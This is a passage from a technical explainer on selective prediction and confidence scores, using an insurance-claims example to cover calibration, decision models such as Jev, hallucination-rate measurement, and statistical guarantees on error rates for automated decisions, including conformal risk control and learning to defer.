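to the total. With ten cases, an error in first place adds 0.293 and an error in last place adds 0.010, about a thirtieth as much. Traub and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC puts too much weight on the most confident errors. They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all N cases instead of by the accepted ones. The result at each coverage is the chance that a case is both accepted and wrong, and they call the area under this new curve AUGRC. An error in first place then adds 0.10 and one in last place still adds 0.01. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, the switch substantially changed the order of the methods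 on five.

The two measures can disagree even with ten cases and two errors:

| | Errors at ranks | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 and 10 | 0.303 | 0.11 |
| Model B | 4 and 5 | 0.194 | 0.13 |

Model A is worse by AURC and better by AUGRC. Luo and colleagues defend AURC's heavy weight on confident errors because confident answers stay in the accepted set as the cutoff rises. This is reasonable if the application will automate only its most confident cases. At 30 percent coverage, model A makes one error and model B makes none. But the insurer automates about 75 percent of its claims, and at 70 percent coverage model A makes one error and model B makes two. An organisation that knows roughly how much it will automate should compare selective risk at that coverage, and use AURC or AUGRC only when it doesn't know.

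### Scores from ordinary classifiers

The cheapest score is the probability a classifier gives its top answer. A neural network first computes a number for each option, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

with T = 1 in the ordinary case. The largest p is the top-class probability. It takes no extra computation, but it is often too high. Training keeps pushing the probability of the labelled answer towards 1 even after the network gets the training example right.

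Recalibration corrects a trained model's scores using held-out cases, which are labelled cases not used in training. Temperature scaling adjusts only the temperature, T. Values above 1 bring the probabilities closer together and values below 1 spread them out, and the team keeps the value that makes the held-out outcomes most probable. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve from old scores to new ones, and isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases. The simplest method sorts the held-out cases into bins by score and replaces each score with the share of cases in its bin that had the predicted outcome. If 10 percent of claims scoring between 0.04 and 0.06 turned out bad, their new score is 0.10.

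Temperature scaling can reorder cases when a model has three or more options, but with only two it never changes their order and so can't improve a poor ranking. For example, suppose one case has probabilities 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another has 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. At T = 0.5, their top probabilities become 0.51 and 0.63, so the second case now ranks above the first. A team that recalibrates a model with three or more options should therefore recheck its risk-coverage curve.

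An ensemble changes the ranking directly. It averages several models' probabilities for each case, so a confident mistake made by only one model loses most of its confidence. Averaging also pulls probabilities towards the middle, which can spoil calibration. Albzour and Lam (2026) observed both effects in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*. They trained two image models to classify 917 pictures of single cervical cells as normal or abnormal, recalibrated each by temperature scaling, and compared the better model with the average of the two. They used five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

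The ensemble showed no statistically significant gain in accuracy over the single model. Its AURC was about half as large (0.0022 against 0.0045) and lower in every fold, but its calibration error was higher (0.0339 against 0.0247). It also missed more abnormal cells (14 against 10). However, its most confident 72.8 percent of predictions contained no errors, so at that coverage a cytologist would see all 14 missed cells. The single model's error-free share was only 18.3 percent, but this comparison is fragile because one confident mistake, at about rank 169, determines that figure. The halved AURC is better evidence. Most cells in the dataset are abnormal, whereas most cells in a screening clinic are normal, so the coverage figures may not carry over.

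A distance score can flag novel cases that a class probability misses. The insurer could take the model's internal representation of the electric scooter fire, a list of numbers that summarises the claim, and measure how far it lies from the ten nearest past claims. If the distance exceeds that of 99 percent of ordinary held-out claims, a person reviews the claim. Distance works poorly as a general measure of confidence, since some unusual claims are easy and the ambiguous ceiling claim has many close neighbours. Recalibration can't turn distance into a probability for truly new cases, because the held-out data contain none.

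### Scores from language models

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answer, and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. The answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the product is just the top-class probability. For a longer answer, the product shrinks with every token. Five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, and wording the same fact differently would change the product. This may explain why Subramani and colleagues found token probabilities too high on multiple-choice questions and too low on longer outputs such as summaries.

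Stated confidence is a number the model gives along with its answer when asked. This method requires no access to the model's internals, but the model generates the number as text, and the number depends on what training rewarded. Agreement between samples also requires no access to internals. The user asks the same question ten times with some randomness in the wording of the replies, groups the replies by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten replies agree that a policy covers slow leaks, the confidence is 0.7. This method requires ten answers instead of one, and it gives a wrong answer a confidence of 1.0 if the model makes the same mistake every time.

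Some systems compute the score from the evidence instead. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, break a scientific claim into conditions that must all hold. A separate model then estimates how strongly the best available sentence supports each condition and how strongly another contradicts it. The confidence score is the largest gap between support and contradiction on any critical condition. In their tests of six language models, raw accuracy differed only modestly, but withholding low-confidence answers cut the error rate substantially at moderate coverage.

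Taking the largest gap means that strong evidence for one condition can produce high confidence even when there is no evidence about another. Suppose a payout requires that the policy was in force and that the pipe burst suddenly. If there is strong evidence for the first condition and none about the second, the verdict would correctly be that information is missing, but the claim would not be sent to a reviewer because the score is high.

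The last source is the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it produces an answer. A team collects activations from answers it has already marked right or wrong, trains a small classifier on them to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and uses the classifier's output as the score. This requires access to the model's internals.

Subramani and colleagues compared such a classifier with token probabilities on a tool-calling task, in which a model must produce the correct commands for other software. They averaged the results over six language models. The last column is their measure of how good the resulting decisions to trust or withhold an answer would be, over all thresholds, with 1 as perfect:

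| Score | Calibration error | Quality of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Token probability, recalibrated in bins | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| Activations from the middle layers | 0.06 | 0.87 |

Recalibration removed almost all the calibration error, but it squeezed the scores into a narrow range around the base rate. The activation score separated right from wrong answers better, and its calibration error was only slightly higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. With one of the models, activation classifiers trained on 25 labelled examples beat recalibration with 1,000. On a third task, summarising scientific papers, the activation score's advantage nearly disappeared (0.78 against 0.77).

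Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues tested activations more widely in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026). Each layer of a language model adds an update to a running internal state, and their method describes that path with eleven measurements, such as how often an update reverses earlier ones. A linear classifier combines these measurements with the top-class probability to produce a new score. They tried nine models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on five sets of 10,000 multiple-choice questions. The new score had a lower AURC than the top-class probability alone in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and question set. The gains were largest where the top-class probability performed worst. For the smallest model on MMLU, AURC fell from 0.505 to 0.287.

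The classifier had an advantage because it learned from 8,000 labelled questions per combination, while the top-class probability used none. The classifier is also specific to the model and the task. In preliminary trials, Eusebi and colleagues trained it on four sets and tested it on the fifth, and it only sometimes beat the top-class probability. An insurer that switched from bicycle claims to house-fire claims would probably need new labels.

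Luo and colleagues trained the stated confidence itself. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, and compared two rewards. The first pays for calibration. With c = 1 for a right answer, c = 0 for a wrong one, and s for the stated confidence, it is

$$c-(s-c)^2.$$

The second rewards ranking correct answers above wrong ones. It ranks a batch of answers by confidence and gives higher-ranked answers more weight. A correct answer adds its weight to the total and a wrong answer subtracts it, so the most confident mistake lowers the total most.

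On questions that require combining several facts, the model trained for calibration had a calibration error of 0.05 and an AURC of 0.51. The model trained for ranking had a far worse calibration error, 0.24, but a better AURC, 0.44. When each model answered only the tenth of the questions it was most confident about, the calibration-trained model was right 53.5 percent of the time and the ranking-trained model 66.0 percent. The ranking-trained model did better because its confidence differed more between right and wrong answers. On questions where the training method made no difference to whether the answer was right, its confidence averaged 0.89 on right answers and 0.52 on wrong ones. The calibration-trained model averaged 0.45 and 0.39, which is close to giving the base rate every time.

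A trial on medical exam questions gives weaker support. Luo and colleagues chose cutoffs on 1,272 questions to reach 75 percent accuracy, then applied them to 1,273 new ones. The model trained for ranking was right on 30 of the 38 answers it kept (78.9 percent). The model trained for calibration was right on 13 of 18 (72.2 percent), below the target. But the cutoffs were so strict that too few answers remained to separate the methods. A third version, trained only for accuracy, had high stated confidence on almost every question and couldn't reach 75 percent at any cutoff. Temperature scaling compressed its confidence scores into the range from 0.38 to 0.62 but didn't change their order.

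### Decision models

In September 2026 the startup TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that returns probabilities instead of text. TypeSafe calls such models "System One models", and most developers call them decision models. Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* that a user sends a document with any number of questions, which can be of three types. A yes/no question returns a number between 0 and 1. A choice question returns one of the listed options, a confidence score and a probability for every option. A rating question returns a number on a scale the user describes.

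OpenAI followed with its Decisions API, built on its GPT-6 Luna model. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), the API became generally available on October 22 and takes the same three types of question. With either product, the insurer could ask a single question, "Should the insurer refuse this claim?", instead of training a claims model.

TypeSafe's founder Diogo Almeida claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) that every answer comes with calibrated probabilities. The announcement defines "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", but this describes ranking, and a score equal to half the true probability would satisfy it. Samira Islam points out in *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages* (2026) that the announcement also takes larger models' predictions as its reference probabilities, so it measures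 agreement with those models, not with the truth.

Islam, an engineer at the software company Verne, used Jev to sort 1,232 customer messages from a public banking dataset into 77 possible topics. Jev chose the right topic 79.5 percent of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1 percent. It gave a confidence of 1.0 to 41 percent of its answers, and 97.5 percent of those were right. Of the answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, only 44 percent were right.

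Fitting a single temperature on 50 labelled messages cut the typical calibration error on the remaining messages from 0.092 to 0.059, and using 400 labels lowered it only to 0.058. With a cutoff chosen to make 95 percent of the automatic answers correct, 58 to 60 percent of the messages could be answered without human review. But Jev gave the correct topic a probability of exactly 0 in about 76 messages, and no recalibration can correct those. The whole run cost about nine cents in fees, so labelling would be the only significant expense for an organisation repeating it on its own data.

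Jev's probabilities are sometimes too extreme and sometimes not extreme enough. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) compared Jev's probabilities for nine facts in police crash reports, such as whether somebody was unbelted, with codes in the official crash records. It found calibration errors from 0.012 to 0.045 and calibration slopes from 0.51 to 1.24. The slope is 1 for a well-calibrated score, below 1 when the probabilities are too extreme, and above 1 when they are not extreme enough. Islam cites an audit by Rafe and Das that found a slope of 1.63 on Texas crash reports when people supplied the correct answers. Islam also cites a test in which Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. It chose face 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9 percent, and was right 19 percent of the time.

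*Jev-IDS* (2026), which applies Jev to detecting attacks on computer networks, notes that a number formatted as a probability is not necessarily calibrated. A team has to check each model's calibration on each task, and again when the provider replaces the model.

Even a perfectly calibrated score shows some calibration error in a finite sample. If 50 claims score 0.9, chance can easily put the share of bad ones 4 points away from 90 percent. *TypedBench* (2026), a benchmark for decision models, therefore compares each model's calibration error with what a perfectly calibrated model would show on a sample of the same size. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) criticizes the usual calibration error for covering only the option the model chose. The other probabilities can matter just as much. If "pay" scores 0.6, the cost of a mistake depends on whether the remaining 0.4 belongs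 to "refuse" or to "ask for the police report". The paper provides an artificial dataset in which the exact probability of every statement is known.

For some uses, a score only has to rank the easy cases above the hard ones. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), Jev labeled texts and passed its less confident cases to Claude Haiku 4.5, a conventional language model. The pair cost 27 percent as much as Haiku alone and scored 0.639 on F1 averaged over the categories, against Haiku's 0.622.

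The services use a default cutoff of 0.50 to turn a yes/no probability into a decision. Hamel Husain and Antaripa Saha tested that cutoff in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (2026). Six decision models, including Jev and OpenAI's, estimated the probability of a failure in each of 100 logs from an AI agent that handles apartment rentals. People had marked each log as passing or as containing a failure, such as a booking that didn't go through. Husain and Saha then compared the default with a cutoff tuned for the best F1, which they chose on four fifths of the logs and tested on the rest.

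Tuning the threshold helped two of the weaker models most: Liquid's d1 and Cloudflare's Clef Flash. OpenAI's model, Perplexity's Decider and Liquid's larger d1-ultra, the three that could reach 80 percent on both precision and recall, gained less. The default threshold therefore hurt some models much more than others, but the sample was too small to say exactly how much more.

A gain from tuning the cutoff doesn't prove the scores were miscalibrated. The F1-maximising cutoff for calibrated scores is half the best achievable F1, so even a perfectly calibrated model would usually get a higher F1 with a cutoff below 0.50.

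Levin (2026), in *Jev-Style Decision Models in MySQL with vsql-ai*, gives an example in which Google's Gemini Decision 1 had to pick out billing questions from 20 support tickets. Two of the ten real billing tickets scored about 0.41, so the default cutoff would have sent them to the wrong queue. Levin considers 20 tickets far too few to set a cutoff and recommends at least 100 to 150 labelled examples of each answer. Levin also quotes OpenAI's guide, which advises developers to set thresholds from their own labelled examples.

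Decision models give a reviewer less information than conventional language models do. Willison notes that a language model can at least produce a justification, reliable or not, while Jev returns only a number. An adjuster who receives the bicycle claim with a score of 0.30 cannot tell whether the receipt, the photo or the customer's history raised the score.

### Measuring how often language models guess

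A conventional language model can abstain by saying that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, measures how often models do this on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions a model failed to answer correctly.

Models differ in how readily they guess, and exams that give no credit for abstaining may encourage guessing. The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model doesn't get right on which it guesses wrongly instead of abstaining. It leaves out right answers, so it differs from selective risk, which is the share of the model's given answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59 of the other 100. Its hallucination rate is 59 percent, and its selective risk is about 6 percent. A second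 model answers 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 66 of the other 600. Its hallucination rate is 11 percent, but its selective risk is about 14 percent. An insurer that wants a chatbot to answer policy questions should care more about selective risk. The hallucination rate is useful for predicting what happens when customers' questions get harder than the test.

### What a calibrated score leaves out

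If the insurer has recalibrated its model and the scores match the frequencies exactly, the expected losses from paying, refusing and reviewing are correct for every group of claims with the same score. The insurer can then take the cheapest action for each score. No other rule that uses only the score will do better, although someone who knows more about a claim can.

Suppose 1,000 claims score 0.05 and 50 of them are bad, which matches the score. Since 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.06, the insurer pays them all and loses 25,000. But 100 of the claims include an invoice from the same repair shop, and 30 of those are bad, compared with 20 of the other 900. An adjuster who has heard rumours about the shop would send its 100 claims to a perfect reviewer for 3,000, which would avoid 15,000 in bad payments. The total loss, including the cost of review, would fall to 13,000.

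The model was calibrated, because calibration only requires that the average outcome among claims with the same score match that score. If the insurer added the shop's name to the model's inputs, the same 1,000 claims could receive scores of 0.30 and about 0.02 instead of 0.05. The calibration error would be zero before and after the change, so the insurer could not have found the shop by measuring calibration error.

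## Guaranteeing an error rate on automated cases

Suppose the insurer agrees to the ceiling of 1 wrongful refusal in every 100 automatic ones. It could try several thresholds on past claims with known outcomes and keep one for which fewer than 1 percent of automatic refusals were wrong. But that low error rate would be partly luck, because the insurer chose the threshold for its results on those same claims.

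A refusal rule that is wrong 2 percent of the time has a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 claims without a mistake. If the insurer tests ten such rules, each on its own 100 claims, there is a 76 percent chance that at least one will have a perfect record. Thresholds tested on the same claims share many of their errors, so trying ten of them creates less bias, but the best result still tends to understate the true error rate. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) warn in *When should we trust the annotation?* that a threshold can meet its target on held-out data and still miss it on new data.

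### An upper bound in place of an observed rate

The remedy is to judge each threshold by the worst error rate that its record leaves plausible:

1. Set aside labelled cases that played no part in training or recalibrating the model, and list the candidate thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the cases it would automate, n, and the errors among them, k.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the selective risk from n and k, and make it stricter to allow for the number of thresholds.
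4. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the target, keep the one that automates the most cases. If there are none, automate nothing.

For errors that simply count as 0 or 1, the bound b is the solution of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j}=\delta.$$

If the true error rate were b, the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n cases would be δ. At any higher error rate, that probability would be lower.

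With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. To certify an error rate below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, the insurer needs 0.99ⁿ to be at most 0.05, which takes 299 automatic refusals without a mistake. With one mistake it needs 473 refusals, and with two it needs 628. Two mistakes in 628 is an observed error rate of 0.3 percent, so at this sample size the observed rate can be no more than about a third of the target.

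If a mistake turns up among the first 299 claims, the insurer can't simply collect 174 more and run the test again at 95 percent confidence. Repeating the test raises the chance of passing by luck, just as trying several thresholds does.

The 299 are covered cases. The insurer automatically refused 500 of 10,000 claims in the sample week, so a random sample of all claims would need about 5,980 to include 299 such refusals. Investigating only claims with high scores is much cheaper.

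### Correcting for several thresholds

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of thresholds. The number of error-free refusals the insurer needs then grows slowly, from 299 with one threshold to 528 with ten and 757 with a hundred.

Suppose the insurer investigates 2,250 past claims that scored 0.95 or higher, and considers four thresholds:

| Refuse at or above | Refusals | Wrong | Observed rate | 95% bound | Bound corrected for four thresholds |
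|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1,500 | 5 | 0.33% | 0.70% | 0.85% |
| 0.98 | 1,800 | 8 | 0.44% | 0.80% | 0.94% |
| 0.97 | 2,000 | 12 | 0.60% | 0.97% | 1.12% |
| 0.95 | 2,250 | 22 | 0.98% | 1.39% | 1.55% |

All four observed rates are below 1 percent, so an insurer that trusted them would automatically refuse cases scoring 0.95 or higher. Under the corrected bound, the threshold must be at least 0.98.

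*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this kind of test to image classifiers. The algorithm sorts the labelled cases by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. It moves to a more permissive threshold if the bound meets the target and to a stricter one if not, halving the range each time. With about 25,000 labelled images this takes 15 tests, so the algorithm gives each test a fifteenth of δ. This is safe if the error rate falls as the threshold rises. Otherwise it may be too lenient, because each result determines which threshold is tested next, and the search could have reached many more than 15 different thresholds.

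On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they set a limit, to hold with 99.9 percent confidence, of 2 percent on how often the right category would be missing from the network's five best guesses. The better of their two networks could answer 59 percent of new images under that guarantee, with an observed error rate of 1.9 percent. When only the best guess counted, it could answer 26 percent under the same 2 percent limit. Every error rate they measured on new images stayed within its bound.

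### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, turned the procedure into a general framework. They presume every threshold λ to be unsafe, meaning that its true risk R(λ) exceeds the target α. They then compute a p-value, which limits the chance of so good a record if the presumption were true, and approve the threshold only if the p-value is small enough. For the threshold λ̂ that the user finally picks, the promise is

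$$\Pr\bigl(R(\hat\lambda)\le\alpha\bigr)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The probability is over the draw of the calibration cases, the labelled cases used to set the threshold. With δ at 0.05, at least 95 of every 100 insurers who followed the procedure on their own data would get a threshold that meets the target. The guarantee does not limit how far the others could miss it.

The framework also allows a less conservative correction called fixed-sequence testing. The insurer orders the thresholds before looking at any outcomes, usually from strict to lenient, then tests each at the full 95 percent confidence level and stops at the first failure. It can approve an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, and the chance of that is at most 5 percent, however many thresholds follow. In the table, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 pass at 95 percent and 0.95 fails, so the insurer may now refuse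 automatically at scores of 0.97 and above.

It may still prefer a threshold of 0.98, because by its own costs, refusing a claim that scores 0.975 loses 37.50 on average, while a perfect review costs 30. Learn then Test allows this choice because its guarantee covers all the approved thresholds at once, so the user can pick any of them for any reason.

The framework can also enforce several limits together, which suits an action rule with separate tests for unfamiliar and ambiguous cases. Angelopoulos and his co-authors tried this on small photographs in ten categories. The system could reject at most 5 percent of ordinary images as unfamiliar. It gave a list of possible categories for each remaining image, and at most 1 percent of these lists could omit the right one. The system rejected more than 99 percent of images from a different collection. The limits were meant to hold with 90 percent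 confidence, and one of the testing methods broke them in 10 percent of random data splits, the most that this confidence level allows.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different promise, a bound on the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\bigr]\le\alpha.$$

Here L is the loss on the next case, and the average runs over both the calibration cases and that next case. If a larger λ means more caution and B is the largest possible loss, the rule picks the smallest λ for which

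$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where R̂ₙ(λ) is the average loss on the n calibration cases. This amounts to adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. With 1,000 cases and losses between 0 and 1, it adds at most 0.1 percentage points, far less than the margins in the insurer's table.

The smaller margin comes with a weaker guarantee, because conformal risk control limits only the average error rate across calibration sets. If half of all calibration sets led to a true error rate of 0.5 percent and the other half to 1.5 percent, the average would be 1 percent and the guarantee would hold, but half of the insurers using the method would be over the ceiling.

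An experiment on images of gut polyps set a target of missing 10 percent of each polyp's pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45 percent of the splits were over 10 percent. An insurer that sets its threshold once and uses it for a year should therefore prefer a guarantee that its threshold will meet the target with high probability to one that holds only on average.

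Conformal risk control also requires that the loss on a case never rises as the rule becomes more cautious. Selective risk breaks this condition. In the earlier example with ten cases, selective risk rose from 0.111 when the rule accepted nine cases to 0.167 when a more cautious rule accepted six. Angelopoulos and his co-authors prove that, without the condition, the average loss can get arbitrarily close to the worst possible loss.

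The insurer could instead apply the method to the share of all claims that it wrongly refuses, because a stricter threshold can never raise that share. In the sample week, it wrongly refused 25 of 10,000 claims, or 0.25 percent, which was well below the ceiling. But 5 percent of the automatic refusals were wrong, so anyone offered a guaranteed error rate needs to know whether it is a percentage of all cases or only of the automated ones.

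Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to selective risk itself. The loss on a case is 0 if the model decides it correctly, 1 if it decides wrongly, and α if the case goes to review. The average of these losses is at most α exactly when the error rate among the automated cases is at most α. The rule takes the smallest confidence threshold that achieves this on the calibration data, and the guarantee carries a penalty:

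$$\text{selective risk}\;\le\;\alpha+\frac{2\max(\alpha,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when one case drops out of the data. If the insurer has 2,000 labelled cases and K averages 5, the penalty is about half a percentage point, so the insurer must aim for an error rate of about 0.5 percent to promise 1 percent. K should be small when the scores rank errors well, but the insurer has to estimate it by resampling its data.

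*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares two older fixes. One replaces each case's loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold. This preserves the full guarantee but is useless with the loss just described. Every correct decision would go to review at some stricter threshold and incur a loss of α, so the average could never fall below α and the insurer would automate nothing. The other fix replaces the average loss, rather than each case's loss, with its highest value at any stricter threshold. It is less conservative, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of a very large calibration set.

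### Guaranteed lists of answers

Conformal methods often produce a prediction set, a list of answers that should contain the right one with a stated frequency. Hard cases get long lists, and a doctor learns nothing from a list of every possible diagnosis. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) therefore uses one threshold to decide which cases get a list and another to decide which answers go on it. The user specifies the minimum share of cases to accept and the maximum average loss on those cases.

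Combining the steps is difficult because, if the acceptance threshold is set from the calibration cases alone, the accepted calibration cases no longer represent an accepted new case. One version of the method, SCRC-T, solves this by recomputing the threshold for every new case with that case included, and it bounds the average loss. The other, SCRC-I, fixes both thresholds once and leaves a wider margin. Its bound holds with a chosen probability, as in Learn then Test.

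The two methods performed almost identically on the ten-category photographs and on more than 35,000 retinal images graded by clinicians from 0 to 4 for diabetic eye disease. SCRC-I had a target loss of 10 percent on both datasets. On the photographs, with a target of accepting 70 percent of the images, raising the confidence level from 90 to 99 percent lowered the measured loss from 9.64 to 9.54 percent and lengthened the average list from 2.446 to 2.460 categories. The changes were small because there were about 10,000 calibration images.

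For the retinal images, the average list had about 2.57 of the five possible grades, even though the system had set aside the cases it was least confident about. A list such as "grade 0, 1 or 2" may help a doctor, but software can't act on it. Similarly, the insurer would still need a person to review any claim whose list had both "pay" and "refuse". The insurer also couldn't assume that lists with a single answer meet the target, because the guarantee averages over lists of every length. Xu and colleagues add that cases without a list have no such guarantee and need a fallback, such as human review.

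### Guarantees for groups

A limit on the average error rate still allows some groups to have much higher error rates than others. Suppose 10 of the 12 wrong refusals in the 0.97 row of the table were among 100 claims from one region. The overall error rate would be 0.6 percent, but the region's would be 10 percent.

A separate guarantee for each group requires separate evidence for each group. If the insurer wants a 1 percent ceiling for each of 20 types of claim, with 95 percent confidence that all of them hold, it needs 597 error-free refusals of each type, or 11,940 in all, compared with 299 for a single overall guarantee. An insurer that refuses 40 electric scooter claims a year would need more than seven years to collect even 299 of them.

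*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* eases the problem by arranging groups in a tree, from all questions down to subjects and then to levels of difficulty within a subject. Despite its name, the method uses the binomial bound from the start of this section, with δ divided by the number of groups. It first applies the threshold of each question's most specific group. If that group has too little data to certify a threshold, or its threshold rejects the question, the question moves up to the next broader group. The method sets each broader group's threshold using only the questions that its subgroups left unanswered, since the threshold will apply only to such questions.

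The paper tested three small language models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, with a 10 percent ceiling and 95 percent confidence. Half the questions set the thresholds and the other half tested them, over 500 random splits:

| Model | Method | Questions answered | Error rate | Splits over 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | One threshold | 84.9% | 7.0% | 11.0% |
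| | Hierarchy | 47.8% | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | One threshold | 69.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| | Hierarchy | 47.5% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | One threshold | 29.4% | 5.4% | 9.4% |
| | Hierarchy | 8.4% | 2.5% | 3.0% |

The single threshold exceeded the error ceiling about twice as often as the 5 percent that the guarantee allows. The paper attributes this to small calibration sets, but a valid bound already accounts for small samples. Two other explanations seem more likely. The method chose from 100 candidate thresholds without correcting for testing that many. Each test half also had fewer than 600 questions, so its observed error rate could exceed 10 percent by chance even when the true rate was lower.

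The hierarchy's better record came mostly from answering fewer questions. With a single threshold strict enough that Qwen answered the same 47.8 percent, the worst-off difficulty group exceeded the error ceiling in 1 percent of splits, the same as with the hierarchy. For Llama, the figures were 2.0 percent with one threshold and 2.2 percent with the hierarchy. The comparison slightly favours the single threshold, because its answer rate had to be supplied, while the hierarchy's was determined from labelled data. Still, an insurer that can't gather separate evidence for each of 20 types of claim could protect most of them by applying a stricter threshold to all claims.

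### What the promise depends on

These guarantees assume that future cases resemble the calibration cases. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change the probability of any result. Learn then Test and Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm make the slightly stronger assumption that all the cases are independent draws from one fixed source. If an insurer calibrates on summer claims and then receives claims for winter storm damage, neither condition holds, and the 95 percent confidence does not extend to the winter claims.

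In the language model experiments, the researchers set one threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then made half the test questions hard. Qwen's error rate exceeded the 10 percent ceiling in 47 percent of splits. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level reduced that to zero. The test was somewhat circular, because "hard" meant that Qwen had low confidence. When another model's confidence defined difficulty, the figures were 31 percent with one threshold and 2 percent with separate ones. Separate thresholds therefore protect well against a change in the mix of known groups, but not against a new kind of question.

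Changing the prompt's wording also broke the guarantee. When the researchers asked Qwen to reason in steps, the error rate with the old threshold was 20.3 percent. Setting a new threshold using answers to the new prompt brought the error rate back down to 6.7 percent, but Qwen then answered only 36 percent of the questions.

The insurer can also break the assumption in a more ordinary way, by calibrating on its existing files. These contain reliable outcomes mainly for claims that people reviewed because the scores were doubtful, and those claims are a poor guide to the ones the system decides alone. The calibration set has to come from the same stream of claims as the automatic decisions, so the insurer has to pay to investigate claims that nobody would otherwise have looked at.

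The calibration labels must also be correct. When the researchers flipped 5 percent of them at random, Qwen's single threshold became stricter and the share of questions answered fell from 84.9 to 56.6 percent. Random mistakes are fairly harmless to the guarantee because most answers are correct, so most flips make a correct answer look wrong and the error rate look too high. An investigator who tends to agree with the model instead marks wrong answers as correct, which makes the error rate look too low. If investigators miss half of the wrongful refusals, a true error rate of 2 percent looks like 1 percent, and more data labelled the same way will not reveal the difference.

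Even when every assumption holds, the ceiling applies only to the average error rate on automated cases, so it does not limit the chance of an error for a particular customer whose claim scored close to the threshold.

A system can also meet any error ceiling by automating almost nothing, so an error guarantee means little without the coverage. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam than ARC Challenge, Qwen and Gemma were wrong on more than 56 percent of questions. No threshold could guarantee an error rate of 10 percent or less, so they answered no questions. Jürgens and colleagues had similar difficulty when they applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Their main model's first choice was right only 13 percent of the time, and the algorithm could guarantee error rates for only a small part of the data. When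 the right molecule only had to be among the top 20 candidates, the system could keep up to 87 percent of the spectra, but only with an error ceiling of 50 percent.

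## Deferring to people who also make mistakes

The examples so far have assumed that the insurer's reviewers are either perfect or wrong on 5 percent of claims, regardless of the type of claim. Real adjusters are excellent on some claims and poor on others, so the insurer can't decide who should handle a claim from the model's uncertainty alone. It has to estimate whether the model or the adjuster is more likely to be right on that claim.

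### The optimal rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule for the case where all errors cost the same. Write x for what the model sees, Y for the true answer and M for the person's answer. The person should decide when

$$\Pr(M=Y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_{y}\Pr(Y=y\mid x).$$

The left side is the chance that the person is right, and the right side is the probability of the model's best answer. If errors have different costs and asking the person costs c(x), the person should decide when

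$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(M,Y)\mid x]+c(x)\;<\;\min_{a}\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(a,Y)\mid x].$$

This is Chow's rule with one change. Chow compared the model's expected loss with a fixed penalty for rejection, and here the penalty varies with the person's skill on each case. As before, the rule assumes that reviewers have time for all the cases they receive.

The policy on the ruined kitchen ceiling covers burst pipes but not slow leaks. Suppose the claim scores 0.45, so paying it loses 225 on average. Adjusters who have only the plumber's note and the photos are right on half of such claims, whether the claims are good or bad. Their mistakes cost 525 per claim on average, and the fee of 30 brings the cost of a review to 555. The insurer should therefore pay the claim automatically, even though the score is very uncertain. A rule that assumed a 5 percent error rate would have put the cost of a review at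 82.50 and sent the claim to an adjuster. A review would save money only if adjusters were right on more than 81 percent of these claims.

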